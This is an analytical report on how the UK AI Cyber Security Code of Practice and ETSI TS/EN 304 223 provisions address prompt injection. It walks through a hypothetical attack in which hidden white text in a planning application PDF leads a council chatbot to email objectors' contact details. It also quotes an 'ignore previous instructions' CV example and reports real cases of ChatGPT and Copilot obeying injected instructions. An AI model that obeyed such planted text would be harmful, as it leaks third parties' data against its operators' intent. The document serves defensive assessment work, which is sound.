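# Prompt injection in the UK AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and ETSI TS 104 223: what the provisions require and whether they can be audited

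## Prompt injection and the documents that respond to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker gets text to the model, which treats it as an instruction, against the intent of those who run the system. The term dates from 2022. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, ranks prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models.

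In January 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (the Code). It has 13 principles and 72 provisions (numbered requirements or recommendations). The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued almost the same provisions as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and as a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. The introductions to all three documents list indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software and justify a separate document. But none of the 72 provisions mentions it, and the glossaries of the Code and the European Standard do not define it, although both define data poisoning (planting malicious material in training data) and model inversion (inferring training data from a model's outputs). Anyone who applies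 the provisions to a system exposed to prompt injection, or judges whether someone else has met them, has to work out which provisions are relevant to the attack and what each would require.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A developer who builds an application on a language model usually starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user input. When a user asks a question, the application joins the system prompt, the conversation so far, the question and any other text the task needs (a web page, a search result, the contents of a file) into one prompt. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The application picks one, adds it to the end of the prompt and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

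At each step, the model thus estimates P(next token | all tokens so far). Those tokens include both the developer's instructions and the contents of the file, in the same sequence. Developers can put markers around the different parts, and companies can train models to give some parts priority, which shifts the probabilities. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is a learned tendency, so nothing in the calculation stops a sentence in the file from influencing the output in the way a sentence in the system prompt does.

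*Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes developers who make an application vulnerable by combining their own instructions with untrusted content and then treating the model's response as if a robust boundary had separated the two. Untrusted content is anything the model reads that an attacker could have written or altered. The post is by David C, technical director for platforms research at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, which published it on 8 December 2025. In the post's example, a recruitment tool asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, so text that the recruiter supplied as data works as an instruction.

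In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in content the system reads, such as a web page, email or file. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system, for instance by telling a shop's chatbot to disregard its rules and offer a refund. David C's description of the indirect kind is slightly narrower, since it assumes the attacker has no direct access to the AI system. Some attackers can both chat with a system and upload files to it, so it seems most useful to classify injections by route, counting the text they type as direct and the text in their files as indirect.

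Whether a prompt injection is direct or indirect determines whose access the attack uses. A direct attacker is a user with a user's permissions, and the operator can identify, limit or ban them. In an indirect attack, the user is usually innocent, and the injected instruction runs with whatever access the user and the system have.

The damage from prompt injection depends on what the application does with the model's output. If it only displays the output, the result is a misleading answer. Many systems now also treat certain outputs as commands to search a database, call another program or send a message. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the NCSC and agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand, covers these systems and calls them agentic AI. Because an agent is built around a language model, it has the model's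 weaknesses, and the guidance uses prompt injection through phishing emails as its example.

### A planning chatbot and an attack on it

In May 2025 ETSI published TR 104 128, a guide with example measures for each provision. One of its scenarios is a council's planning chatbot. In the UK, local councils decide most applications to build or extend a property, and neighbours can object in writing.

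Suppose the chatbot can also read PDFs that applicants upload, query the council's case database and send email. These abilities and the attack below are hypothetical and do not come from the ETSI guide.

1. An applicant uploads a supporting statement as a PDF. On one page, in white type on a white background, is an instruction to find everyone who has objected to the application and email their names, addresses and telephone numbers to the applicant.
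2. A planning officer asks the chatbot to summarise the application. The software extracts the text of the PDF, in which white type and black type look the same, and places it in the prompt along with the system prompt and the officer's request.
3. The model's output includes a database query for the objectors. The software runs the query, because the chatbot has permission to make it, and adds the results to the prompt.
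4. The model's next output is an email containing those results. The software sends it. The officer then receives a summary of the application, which may look entirely normal.

The applicant had no access to the case database and used the chatbot's instead. The database returned records to an account with the right to see them, and the mail server accepted a message from an authorised sender. No password leaked and no component crashed. The same attack might fail on one attempt and work on the next because the model's output is probabilistic, so the council can learn little from one harmless run with a hostile PDF.

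### Why no reliable fix exists

Security engineers tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, which suggests that a fix should exist. Applications use SQL to query databases. Websites used to build queries by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, so a visitor who typed SQL into a form could read or change the whole database. Parameterised queries solved this by having the application send the database a query with a blank in it and supply the visitor's input separately. The database engine never interprets that input as an instruction.

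David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because language models do not inherently separate instructions from data. A database engine does, so a mitigation can enforce the separation. The same is true of several other classic vulnerabilities. Some ARM processors, for example, tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce the tags. A language model, according to David C, only predicts the next token. Researchers are trying to detect injection attempts, to train models to favour instructions over instruction-like data, and to mark for the model which part of the prompt is data. In David C's account, all of these methods try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

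These measures have some value. David C cites Microsoft's finding that marking off data sections makes injection harder. He is much less favourable to filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways. He also warns buyers about any product said to "stop" prompt injection.

The post states its conclusion with varying certainty, saying both that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be and that there is "a good chance" it never will be. Its advice to organisations is firmer. Security teams and risk owners should know that prompt injection will remain a residual risk, which no product or appliance can fully remove. The technical claim concerns current language models. David C offers no proof that a future design could not separate instructions from data, but that possibility does not reduce the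 risk to systems in operation today.

David C proposes treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead of as code injection. A confused deputy is a privileged component that an attacker without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. The planning chatbot fits this description well. Engineers can usually fix a classic confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". Designers therefore need to assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instruction, and rely on safeguards outside the model to limit what happens next. If the council's software could not send objectors' details to an outside address, the hidden text in the PDF might still steer the model, but the email would not go out. Where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

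Models have no fix for prompt injection, but an organisation can still do a good deal to protect the system around the model. The lack of a fix also makes it harder to judge whether the provisions have been met. An assessor checking defences against SQL injection can look for parameterised queries, but for prompt injection they must decide whether a set of partial measures is enough.

The NCSC's later advice takes the same approach. In May 2026 it published a summary of the joint guidance on agents, which told organisations never to give an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. It issued interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models carried out unsanctioned or unintended activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic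 AI Systems* lists the main measures as sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), human oversight and tight control of access, all of which contain an agent that has gone wrong. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance to replace the interim advice. Its December 2025 post remains its fullest explanation of why prompt injection is hard to fix.

### From the 2023 guidelines to a European Standard

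The provisions derive from the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The NCSC published these guidelines with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in November 2023, and 19 international partners endorsed them. DSIT turned the guidelines into a draft code. Its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, open from 15 May to 9 August 2024, proposed a "two-part intervention" consisting of a voluntary code followed by a global standard based on it.

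DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* records 123 responses, mostly from organisations. Eighty per cent of respondents supported the two-part plan, and between 83% and 90% supported each of the draft's 12 principles. After the consultation, the UK government added a thirteenth principle, on the end of a system's life, and two stakeholder groups, data custodians and affected entities.

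Respondents also wanted to know how to put the principles into practice. According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the department commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos who co-leads the OWASP list that ranks prompt injection first. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft. The Code and the guide came out on 31 January 2025, and the government committed to submitting both to ETSI.

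ETSI published the Code's provisions as TS 104 223 in April 2025. A month later, the implementation guide became the basis of TR 104 128, the guide with the planning chatbot. TS 104 223 then went through ETSI's approval procedure for European Standards between 8 September and 8 December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), EN 304 223, gives 8 December as its adoption date, the day the NCSC published David C's post. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, a trade news report, dates publication to 15 January 2026, but the standard itself is dated December 2025. A companion specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformance.

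National standards organisations approved the EN by vote, which gives it more weight than the earlier specification. They had until 31 March 2026 to announce the standard, and until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

The UK has apparently not yet updated its own Code to match the ETSI version. DSIT promised in January 2025 to update both the Code and its guide, and a year later techUK, the UK technology industry's trade association, wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that this would happen "soon". As of 19 May 2026, the government's web page for the Code showed no change since its first publication. In July 2026 the responsible team moved from DSIT to the new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The contents list of DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026),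 from September, has no entry for a revised Code. An unannounced revision since May is possible, but the January 2025 text is probably still current.

For most purposes the delay makes little difference, because the provisions in the two documents match almost word for word. ETSI renumbered them, so provision 2.6 of the Code is 5.1.2-6 in the EN. It added a few cross-references and changed "may" to "can" in two provisions, 8.3 (5.2.4-3) and 13.1 (5.5.1-1). It also turned the Code's unnumbered recommendation that organisations consider pre-deployment testing into a note. The NCSC already works from the ETSI versions. David C aligned the advice on prompt injection with TS 104 223, and the agency's May 2026 guidance on agents points to the EN for good practice.

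### What "voluntary", "shall" and "should" mean

The Code is voluntary, and ignoring it carries no penalty in itself. Like standards bodies, DSIT uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for what is possible. An organisation that claims to follow the Code has to meet every "shall" that applies to it, but it can depart from a "should" and still make that claim. Some provisions contain both. Under 2.7 (5.1.2-7), an organisation that works with an external provider shall carry out a due diligence assessment and should ensure that the provider adheres to the Code.

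The EN takes its definitions of these verbs from ETSI's drafting rules, which reserve "shall" for requirements in the same way. Like the Code, the EN is not compulsory for companies. The September 2026 deadline applies to national standards organisations, not to councils or software suppliers. The EN relates its roles to those in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, but it lists the act only as an informative reference and contains no statement that conforming to the standard satisfies the act.

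Voluntary texts can still become binding. A customer can write the Code into a contract, which the recommendation in 2.7 encourages, and a government can write a standard into law. IDM gives the example of Australia, where since March 2026 makers and suppliers of internet-connected consumer devices have had to meet security requirements based on an earlier ETSI standard, EN 303 645. In the UK, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that the government would explore stronger protection for essential services against AI risks through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with the details still to be settled.

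An organisation's legal duties apply whether or not it adopts the Code. If the planning chatbot emailed objectors' details to an applicant, the council would be accountable under UK data protection law, and having followed a voluntary code would be at most part of its defence.

### Who has to do what

The Code and the EN assign provisions to roles, and one organisation can hold several. Suppose that the council bought its chatbot from a supplier, which had built it on another company's model. The roles would then fall roughly like this:

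| Role | Who holds it, under the Code | In the planning example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whoever creates or adapts an AI model or system | The model company and the supplier; arguably the council |
| System Operator | Whoever embeds or deploys a model and system in their infrastructure, or does so for others under contract | The council, and the supplier if it runs the chatbot for the council |
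| Data Custodian | Whoever controls permissions for the system's data and the integrity of that data, or sets policy for its use | The council team in charge of the case database |
| End-user | Employees and UK consumers who use the system | Planning officers, and residents who consult the chatbot |
| Affected entity | People and technologies that the system does not directly affect, and that need not interact with it | The objectors, on a generous reading |

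The last definition is odd because it seems to exclude people who are directly affected, though DSIT presumably created the category for them. An objector whose telephone number reaches a hostile neighbour, for example, is directly affected in any ordinary sense. ETSI kept the wording. The sensible reading is that affected entities are those affected by a system they do not use, but an assessor who read the definition literally could disagree.

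The council's role is also uncertain, and this matters more. In DSIT's examples, an organisation that only uses third-party AI components is likely to be a System Operator. But a Developer is anyone who creates or adapts a model or a system, and a council that writes its own system prompt and connects the chatbot to its case database and email has surely changed the system, even if it never touched the model. Neither document specifies whether this kind of configuration counts as adapting, though reading "adapting" to include it fits the text better. Principle 8, which covers the documentation of prompts, applies primarily to Developers, so a council classed only as a System Operator would fall largely outside it even if it wrote the chatbot's instructions.

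## Finding the provisions that apply to prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection appears only in the introductions to the three documents, once in each, alongside data poisoning and model obfuscation. Of these risks, only data poisoning comes up again in the provisions. For example, under provision 3.1 (5.1.3-1), threat modelling should address data poisoning attacks, and provision 8.2 (5.2.4-2) requires Developers to document where public training data came from because someone may have poisoned it.

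The introductions contain no "shall", so they place no duty on anyone, but if a provision has two plausible readings, they give an assessor some reason to prefer the one that deals with a risk the drafters named. ETSI's announcement of TS 104 223 gives a similar reason, since it presents the specification as targeted guidance for risks that include indirect prompt injection. Both help only after the assessor has found a provision to interpret.

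### What the definitions cover

Three glossary definitions help identify the provisions that apply to prompt injection. DSIT defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs" so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. It defines a prompt as an input that directs or guides a model's response and can include questions, instructions or context. Sanitisation means cleaning and validating data or inputs to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. ETSI kept all three definitions.

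They fit the attack on the planning chatbot well. The software puts the text of the applicant's PDF into the prompt as context, so the hidden line is an input. The applicant wrote it to manipulate the model, and the council did not intend the email that resulted. The upload is therefore an adversarial attack, and 2.2 (5.1.2-2) requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that their systems can withstand such attacks. The hidden line is also malicious content in an input, so the duty to sanitise inputs under 5.4.1 (5.2.1-4.1) also applies.

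This route doesn't lead very far, though. The word "adversarial" appears in only one provision, 2.2, and "sanitisation" only in 5.4.1. "Prompts" appears in two, 2.3 (5.1.2-3) and 8.3 (5.2.4-3), which both concern records of the prompts that an organisation builds into its system. That makes four provisions out of 72. The definitions also have some gaps:

- The phrase in 2.2 is "adversarial AI attacks", which is not quite the defined term. The Code has a separate entry for "adversarial AI" that connects the two, but ETSI left it out of both the specification and the European Standard. Someone could argue that the phrase in the ETSI texts means attacks carried out with AI. This seems a weak argument, especially as 2.2 also covers "unexpected inputs".
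- An adversarial attack needs an attacker. Suppose a surveyor's letter in the case file innocently asks the reader to forward it to all the neighbours, and the chatbot does so. The model has treated data as an instruction, but nobody attacked it. Only the words "unexpected inputs" would cover this case.
- Data poisoning, as defined, affects training datasets. Text planted in a document that the model reads while in use falls outside the definition, so the fairly detailed provisions on poisoned data don't help.
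- The definition of a prompt puts instructions and context in one category, much as a language model does. No glossary has a term for untrusted content, and no provision tells an organisation to treat an applicant's PDF differently from an officer's question. The closest is 2.6 (5.1.2-6), which covers data sources whether "internal or external". But the council's case database is internal and full of text that applicants and objectors wrote.

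ETSI added a definition of "input data" (data for which an AI system calculates an output) that would cover the PDF, but none of the provisions uses the term.

### How the ETSI guide defines prompt injection

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) does define prompt injection, as an attack that uses prompts to exploit a weakness in an AI model, leading to "unintended or harmful outputs". The definition focuses on the output and doesn't mention third-party content or the confusion of data with instructions that makes the attack possible. It covers the planning attack only if the applicant's PDF counts as a prompt, which the broad definition of "prompt" allows.

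It also covers jailbreaks, in which a user bypasses a model's restrictions through prompting. A resident who gets the planning chatbot to write insults about a neighbour has used a prompt that produces harmful output. Here the user is the attacker, and most of the damage is in the text itself. In the PDF attack, the user is an innocent planning officer, and the damage comes from the chatbot's access to the database and email. Filtering offensive replies might stop the resident's attack but would not stop the applicant's.

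ETSI puts the misuse of AI systems outside the guide's scope, although its definition of prompt injection covers some kinds of misuse. The guide also mentions jailbreaking several times without defining it, mostly in examples for companies that provide models. A council that tested only whether its staff could provoke a harmful reply could say it had tested for prompt injection as ETSI defines it, even if it had never planted an instruction in a document.

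The guide's examples are better than its definition. Three of them, under 3.1.3 (5.1.3-1.3), 3.2 (5.1.3-2) and 9.1 (5.2.5-1), mention indirect prompt injection, and the last two give PDFs as a possible route for the attack.

The guide is less consistent about whether prompt injection is an adversarial attack. Its advice on staff training lists the two as if they were separate, while its example of a disaster recovery plan treats prompt injection as one kind of adversarial attack. If they were separate, 2.2 would apply to prompt injection only through "unexpected inputs". ETSI evidently thinks that 2.2 covers prompt injection, since its example for that provision recommends that the developers of a chatbot validate inputs to prevent it.

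In total, the guide mentions prompt injection under about 15 provisions. This makes it a useful index, but an incomplete one. There is no mention under 2.6, which limits the system's permissions, under Principle 4 on human oversight, or under Principle 12 on monitoring. In the planning example, those are the controls most likely to stop the email or reveal that the chatbot had sent it. (For 2.6, ETSI does warn that an attacker can coerce an AI system into taking actions, which describes the same problem without the name.)

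The guide can support a particular reading of a provision, but it can't add a requirement. ETSI presents its examples as some of the possible ways to meet the provisions, and leaves methods of verifying conformity out of scope.

### Whether other documents add requirements

Much more detailed catalogues of attacks and defences exist, and the ETSI texts refer to three that are especially relevant:

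- The AI Exchange from OWASP covers threats to AI systems and tools for testing them, and runs to more than 130 pages.
- ATLAS is a knowledge base of attacks on AI and ways to mitigate them, from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation.
- A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

What the provisions leave out would matter much less if an organisation had to follow these catalogues to conform. Whether this is required depends partly on which text the organisation uses.

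In the Code, DSIT cites outside publications at the start of most principles and describes them as signposts. In TS 104 223, ETSI listed 21 publications, including all three catalogues, as normative references. In EN 304 223, ETSI moved the same 21 to the informative references and marked the normative references "Not applicable". The wording of the provisions did not change.

ETSI's *Normative & informative references* says that normative references are necessary for applying a standard, while informative references only help the reader with a subject. The European Standard describes its informative references as "not required for conformance".

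Under the April 2025 specification, a customer could have argued that a supplier that ignored the catalogues' recommendations against prompt injection had not applied the specification. The specification describes its normative references as necessary for its application, and the catalogues deal with prompt injection in detail.

This argument was never very strong, because no "shall" provision in TS 104 223 requires anyone to carry out a control from OWASP or MITRE. ETSI's advice to drafters gives, as its example of a normative reference, a sentence saying that a test method "shall be as specified" in a particular clause of another standard. TS 104 223 contains nothing like that. It cites the catalogues only in the lines of references above the principles, never inside a provision, and both it and the Code describe those lines as signposts.

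Taking the list literally would also have odd results. It includes an Amazon white paper, a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and both a draft and the final version of NIST's framework for managing AI risk. An organisation could hardly comply with all of them, and some contain nothing that looks like a requirement. The references to the AI Exchange and ATLAS have no date, so under ETSI's rules the latest version applies. OWASP could therefore have changed what the specification required by editing the AI Exchange.

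At most, the normative label gave an assessor grounds to expect that an organisation had consulted the catalogues, for instance when listing threats under Principle 3, where all three appear. The European Standard removes those grounds. An assessor can still use OWASP's material as evidence of good practice when deciding whether a system's design is adequate under 2.2, but an organisation would not fail solely because it chose other measures.

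A party can make the argument if the contract cites TS 104 223 by number, but not if it cites EN 304 223. A customer who wants particular defences against prompt injection would do better to write them into the contract than to rely on either list.

### The provisions that matter most

Since no requirements come in from outside, the remaining method is to follow the attack through the system and identify the provisions relevant to each step. The table lists a provision if ignoring it would make the planning attack easier to carry out, harder to stop or harder to investigate. The selection involves some judgement. Some assessors would include 5.4 (5.2.1-4), which requires sensitive data to be protected against unauthorised access. The table omits it because the case database released the objectors' details to an account that had permission to see them.

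| Code | ETSI | Verb | Role named | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 5.1.2-2 | shall | Developer, System Operator | Design that withstands attacks and unexpected inputs |
| 2.3 | 5.1.2-3 | shall | Developer | Audit trail for models, datasets and prompts |
| 2.6 | 5.1.2-6 | shall | Developer, System Operator | Limits on permissions in other systems |
| 3.1 | 5.1.3-1 | shall; should | Developer, System Operator | Threat analysis (shall); threat modelling of AI-specific attacks (should) |
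| 3.1.1 | 5.1.3-1.1 | shall | None; the principle covers Developers and System Operators | New threat modelling when settings change |
| 3.1.3 | 5.1.3-1.3 | shall | System Operator | Choice of controls in line with risk tolerance |
| 3.2 | 5.1.3-2 | shall; should | Developer, System Operator | Disclosure of unresolved threats (shall), in detail (should) |
| 3.4 | 5.1.3-4 | should | Developer, System Operator | Continuous review, given the risk that remains |
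| 4.1 | 5.1.4-1 | should | Developer and/or System Operator | Capability for human oversight |
| 4.3 | 5.1.4-3 | shall | Developer and/or System Operator | Technical support for oversight used as a risk control |
| 5.4.1 | 5.2.1-4.1 | shall | Developer, Data Custodian, System Operator | Checks and sanitisation of data and inputs |
| 6.5 | 5.2.2-5 | shall | Developer, System Operator | Incident and recovery plans |
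| 7.3 | 5.2.3-3 | shall | Developer, System Operator | Fresh evaluation of released models before use |
| 8.3 | 5.2.4-3 | should | Developer | Log of changes to system prompts |
| 9.1 | 5.2.5-1 | shall | Developer | Security testing before release |
| 9.2 | 5.2.5-2 | shall | System Operator, with Developer support | Testing before deployment |
| 9.2.1 | 5.2.5-2.1 | should | Developer, System Operator | Independent security testers |
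| 9.4.1 | 5.2.5-4.1 | should | Developer | Evaluation of outputs for unintended influence |
| 10.2.1 | 5.3.1-2.1 | shall | System Operator | Guidance for users on limitations and failures |
| 11.2 | 5.4.1-2 | should | Developer | New security tests after major updates |
| 12.1 | 5.4.2-1 | shall | System Operator | Logs of system and user actions |
| 12.2 | 5.4.2-2 | should | System Operator | Analysis of logs for anomalies and breaches |

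Fifteen of these 22 provisions contain a "shall". The other seven are only recommendations, and they include some of the most useful defences. A council could keep logs and never analyse them, or build a chatbot with no means of human oversight, and still claim to follow the Code. The "shall" in provision 4.3 applies only to organisations that rely on oversight to control a risk, so it would not bind a council that relied on other controls.

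### Who is responsible in the planning example

The definitions alone do not make clear whether a council that configures a bought-in model is a Developer. A scenario in the ETSI guide comes close to settling the question. In it, a local council "develops and uses" the planning chatbot, while an outside company owns the model and provides access to it. A council that writes the system prompt and connects the chatbot to its case database and email is therefore both a Developer and a System Operator.

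DSIT's table of example organisations is less helpful because the council does some of what two of its entries describe. One is the organisation that only uses third-party components, and the other is an organisation that creates an AI system for its own use, which is "likely" to be a Developer. ETSI left this table out, so an assessor working from the European Standard has only the definitions and the guide.

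The council's dual role matters because five provisions in the table (2.3, 8.3, 9.1, 9.4.1 and 11.2) name only Developers. If the council were only a System Operator, it could leave all five to the model company, which did not write the council's system prompt and may not know what the council has connected to the model. As a Developer, the council has to keep the audit trail and carry out the security tests for its own part of the system. The model company's test results would be useful evidence about the model, but they could not show whether a hidden instruction in a PDF can reach the case database.

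The applicant who uploads the PDF is an End-user only if they also use the chatbot. Otherwise they are at most an affected entity, a group that can include people who do not use the system. Neither the Code nor the ETSI texts have a category for people who supply content that an AI system reads.

This affects 9.4.1, the provision that comes closest to describing prompt injection. Under it, Developers should check that a model's outputs do not give "System Operators or End-users" unintended influence over the system. Read literally, that covers an officer or resident who types hostile text into the chatbot, but not an applicant who hides it in a supporting statement. The duty in 2.2 to withstand attacks is not limited to those two groups, so the council would do better to base its tests with hostile documents on 2.2 and the general testing duties in 9.1 and 9.2.

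## Assessing the threat and disclosing the risk that remains

Several of the provisions relevant to the planning attack concern what an organisation knows about a risk and whom it tells. A council would reach the first of them when deciding to build a system and the last when planning for a flaw that no update will fix. The table of 22 provisions omits two of them, 2.1 (5.1.2-1) and 11.1.1 (5.4.1-1.1), because their link to the attack is less direct.

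### Deciding whether to build the system

Under 2.1, a System Operator and/or Developer shall carry out a "thorough assessment" as part of deciding whether to create an AI system. They must document the need the system would meet, the security risks and the strategies for mitigating them. Prompt injection is easiest to deal with at this point, because the council can still decide that the chatbot will not send email or does not need a language model. ETSI's guide recommends considering doing without a language model for simple summarisation, where an algorithm built for the task may be more appropriate.

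The guide is less helpful about which risks to assess. For a chatbot, ETSI suggests focusing on internal data, abuse, and the legal and reputational cost of misleading or inappropriate content. The planning attack causes harm through an email, so the council would do better to start by listing what outsiders can write and what the chatbot can do. ETSI's general advice to cover the system's integrations with other software is at least closer to this approach.

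An assessor can check the date on the document, since an assessment written after the council signed the contract can't have informed the decision. It is harder to judge whether the assessment was thorough. One assessor might accept a page that lists prompt injection as a known weakness of language models. Another might want evidence that the council considered a version without email, and its reasons for rejecting it. The stricter reading seems closer to the provision's purpose, but the text does not require it.

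### Whether a threat model can leave out prompt injection

Threat modelling means working out how someone might attack a system and what to do about it. Provision 3.1 (5.1.3-1) requires Developers and System Operators to analyse the threats to "their systems" and manage the security risks. Their threat modelling should also include regular reviews and address attacks specific to AI, "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". (Membership inference is working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data.)

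All three examples concern training data. The council did not train its model, so these attacks are mainly the model company's problem. The list omits prompt injection, the AI-specific attack most likely to affect the council's own system. A council that copied the three examples into a template would have a threat model with almost nothing about its chatbot.

One can reasonably argue from the text that such a threat model conforms. "Such as" introduces examples, and the sentence containing them uses "should" rather than "shall", so it is only a recommendation. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* expects organisations to follow recommendations unless the type of model makes them inapplicable, but a guide can't make a recommendation mandatory.

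The opposing argument relies on the requirement to analyse threats to "their systems". ETSI's April 2025 specification defines risk assessment as a process that includes identifying potential threats to a system's security or functionality. Prompt injection is one of those threats for a chatbot that reads strangers' PDFs and can send email, so an analysis that omits it has not fully analysed the threats to that system.

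A threat model that omits prompt injection should fail provision 3.1 if the system feeds untrusted content to a language model, but could pass if the system is, say, a fraud detector that takes only transaction data. An assessor who worked only from the wording of 3.1 would have no reason to notice the omission, so the assessor has to know about prompt injection already.

A more common problem will probably be an entry that names prompt injection but gives no detail. ETSI's guide recommends recording the likelihood and severity of each threat, listing mitigations from OWASP or MITRE, and mapping how data flows through the application. It also recommends covering model functions that the application does not use, such as reading images. That is good advice for the council, because an applicant could put an instruction in a scanned picture as easily as in white text.

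### New threat modelling when the configuration changes

Under 3.1.1 (5.1.3-1.1), an organisation shall carry out threat modelling and risk management to address any security risks that arise when it adds or updates a setting or configuration option. This applies at every stage of the system's life, although the April 2025 specification defines threat modelling as taking place during design and development. The provision also makes it difficult to argue that threat modelling is optional, because repeating the process assumes that the organisation has already done it.

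Connecting the chatbot to email is clearly a configuration change. Editing the system prompt should count too, since 8.3 (5.2.4-3) refers to "system prompts or other model configuration". The case is harder if the council starts filing residents' emails in the case database, because this gives outsiders a new way to reach the model without anyone changing the chatbot's settings. Read literally, 3.1.1 does not apply, and only the regular reviews that 3.1 recommends would pick up the change.

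This is one of the easier provisions to audit, because an assessor can compare the log of configuration changes with the threat model's revision dates and ask about any change without a matching review. For a change of font or greeting, a one-line note that it raises no security risk should be enough.

### When a Low rating is justified

Provision 3.1.3 (5.1.3-1.3) requires System Operators to apply controls to the risks they have identified. They can take into account "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". ETSI suggests scoring risks by impact and likelihood. In an example from its guide, an organisation rates indirect prompt injection High when it uses a chatbot for recruitment and Low when it uses the chatbot to summarise internal documentation.

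ETSI does not explain the ratings, but the likely reasoning is sensible. CVs come from strangers who want a particular result and may be willing to cheat to get it. Internal documents come from employees, who usually have no wish to attack their employer, and a bad summary does limited harm.

The trouble is that internal documents often include outside text, such as forwarded emails and suppliers' proposals. The council's case files are internal, and applicants and objectors wrote much of what is in them. There is also evidence that attacks through ordinary office material work:

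- After OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate its AI agent, Fortune (2025) reported.
- In a 2025 test, a user asked ChatGPT to go through the day's emails for material on onboarding new staff. One email, written as a routine project update, contained instructions to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. ChatGPT obeyed about half the time, according to @IT's *ChatGPTを「AIへのプロンプトインジェクションは防げない」前提で守る方法 OpenAIが解説* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's account of the test.
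- EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's office assistant 365 Copilot, allowed an indirect injection to extract data without any action by the user, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

A Low rating therefore seems justified only if outsiders can't get text into the documents and the system can do nothing except show a summary to a person. The planning chatbot meets neither condition. An assessor who finds "internal documents: Low" in a risk register should ask for a sample of the documents and check who wrote them.

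Scoring by likelihood is also weak because attackers can keep trying. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will look for whatever gets through. The council should probably give more weight to what one successful attack could do than to how often attacks fail.

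### Whether an organisation can accept any risk it likes

An obvious objection to 3.1.3 is that it lets organisations set their own standard, since it specifies no minimum. A council could record a high tolerance for risk, decide that having officers approve emails would cost too much, and leave the chatbot as it is. The provision also refers to *corporate* risk tolerance, but the people most at risk in the planning attack are the objectors, who had no part in setting that tolerance.

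The argument against a fixed list of controls is that a baseline has to be proportionate. ETSI's scenarios include a small online shop, a hospital and a council, and a fixed list would be too demanding for the shop's product recommendations or too weak for the hospital's appointments. The list would also go out of date quickly.

The objection is right about 3.1.3 on its own. An assessor can check that the organisation wrote down its risk tolerance before choosing controls, gave reasons for its ratings, and chose controls that match them. The assessor can't fail an organisation under this provision merely for tolerating too much risk. But the organisation must still apply some control to an identified risk, because the wording is "shall apply", and other duties have no exception for cost. These include designing a system to withstand attacks under 2.2 (5.1.2-2), limiting its permissions under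 2.6 (5.1.2-6), and disclosing unresolved threats under 3.2 (5.1.3-2). A high risk tolerance does not excuse a council from any of these duties, or from data protection law. A customer relying on a supplier's claim to follow the Code should ask to see its statement of risk tolerance, because two suppliers could make the same claim with very different controls.

### A threat-model entry for the planning chatbot

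An entry that would give an assessor something to check might look like this. The details are hypothetical, like the attack itself.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Indirect prompt injection through documents in a planning application |
| Possible attackers | Applicants, their agents and objectors; none of them needs access to the chatbot |
| Ways in | Uploaded PDFs, including hidden text and text in images; letters and comments in the case database |
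| Possible harm | The chatbot emails objectors' contact details to an applicant, or leaves objections out of a summary |
| Likelihood | High: anyone who submits an application can try, and some have a motive |
| Severity | High: the council can't recall an email, and objectors could face harassment |
| Controls | Officer approval for every email to an outside address; case queries that return objections without contact details; a check for hidden text in uploads |
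| Remaining risk | The model may still follow a hidden instruction and give an officer a false or incomplete summary |
| Decision | The head of planning accepts the remaining risk, with reasons and a date |
| Next review | In six months, or sooner if the council edits the system prompt, adds a source of text or gives the chatbot a new function |
| People to inform | Planning officers, and residents who use the chatbot |

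The row for the decision goes beyond the 72 provisions, none of which requires a named person to accept the remaining risk. Without a named person, it is hard to tell whether an organisation accepted a risk or overlooked it.

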